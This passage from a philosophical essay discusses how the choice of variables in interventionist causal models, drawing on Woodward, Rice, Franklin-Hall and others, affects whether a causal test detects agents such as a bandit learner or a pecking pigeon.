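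List's *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022) distinguishes the two kinds of level within a general framework, which is meant to clarify how levels of explanation might or might not correspond to layers in the world. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (2019), Gebharter uses a probabilistic model to argue against List's account of free will, concluding that if physics is deterministic, nobody could have done otherwise at the level of agents either. The causal test for agency doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because a deterministic program can pass it.

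### Choosing variables for a purpose

Woodward answers that a choice of variables is good or bad relative to a purpose. In 2016 he proposed criteria for researchers who want to represent and explain causes, and Rice (2024) lists seven of them in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*. Each variable should be something an experimenter could clearly set, should have unambiguous effects, and should be possible to change independently of the others. Together, the variables should meet the causal Markov condition, which roughly means that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. The relationships between variables should be as close to deterministic as possible and stay the same when background conditions change, and the resulting graph should be accurate.

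These criteria exclude many of the troublesome lists. A list that includes total cholesterol fails because that variable has ambiguous effects. The seeing mouse's list fails the causal Markov condition if it omits the location of the cheese, which is a shared cause. Data can sometimes reveal bad variables too, and *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) proposes a statistical method for detecting them. On this approach the modeller chooses the purpose, but whether a variable serves it depends on the system.

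The criteria are biased against finding agents, though. In round two, the bandit learner's choice rule is deterministic and stable if the list of variables includes its memory, and neither if it doesn't. Favouring deterministic and stable relationships therefore means choosing the list with memory, on which the test finds no agent. The same bias arises beyond the bandit, because the test identifies agents by rules that change when the world changes, and a modeller who prefers stable rules will tend to choose variables that make such changes disappear. Woodward didn't intend his criteria for finding agents. Two modellers who accept them may still need to say whether they want the most stable causal explanation or a description of what adapts.

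Rice thinks the criteria are too narrow because scientists also build models for other purposes. He puts more weight on what is available, including measurements, data and mathematical techniques, and calls this the "tyranny of availability". A modeller can then claim only to have chosen the best available variables. On this view, a verdict of "no agent" from a model without the right measurements is weak evidence about the system.

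In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) doubts that a theory of causes based on interventions can justify choosing even moderately abstract variables. Her example is a pigeon that pecks at any red target and has just pecked at a scarlet one. Most people would say that it pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. Woodward had argued for this answer with a principle of proportionality, which says that the values of the cause should correspond one to one with the values of the effect. But a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" corresponds to "peck or don't peck" just as well as one with the values "red" and "not red".

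One could require the variable to cover all the ways the pigeon might come to peck. This requirement favours red over scarlet, but it also favours "a red target, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the brain" over red. Preferring stable relationships doesn't help, because one can add to the variable's definition whatever conditions each of these causes needs, such as good light for the red target. The relationship is then perfectly stable but explains almost nothing.

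Franklin-Hall writes about explanations, not tests for agents, but the choice of variables matters for the test as well. Suppose half of the red targets are scarlet and half crimson, and the trainer stops rewarding pecks at crimson ones. The pigeon learns to stop pecking at them. A modeller who records "red or not red" sees pecks at red targets fall from 100% to 50%, while one who records only "scarlet or cyan" sees no change.

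Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the interventionist theory does favour moderately abstract explanations, because they strike the right balance between specificity and generality. If he is right, two modellers have a reason to avoid both single shades and endless disjunctions. But the lists for the thermometer are all moderately abstract, so the modellers couldn't choose between them on that basis.

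Franklin-Hall sees two ways to justify the choice of variables if interventions alone can't. A theory could require variables to stand for natural properties, as the philosopher David Lewis proposed for causes. One of the modellers might then be wrong, but nobody has a test for naturalness independent of what scientists already use. Alternatively, a theory could appeal to people's interests and abilities. The philosopher John Campbell suggests preferring variables that people can manipulate, for example by talking to someone instead of altering their neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then change with the available tools, and that astronomers explain stars that nobody can manipulate.

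The objection is weaker for the causal test, since it consists of experiments that somebody must at least be able to describe. Campbell's rule would lead two modellers with the same tools towards the same variables, though modellers with different tools could still reach different verdicts.
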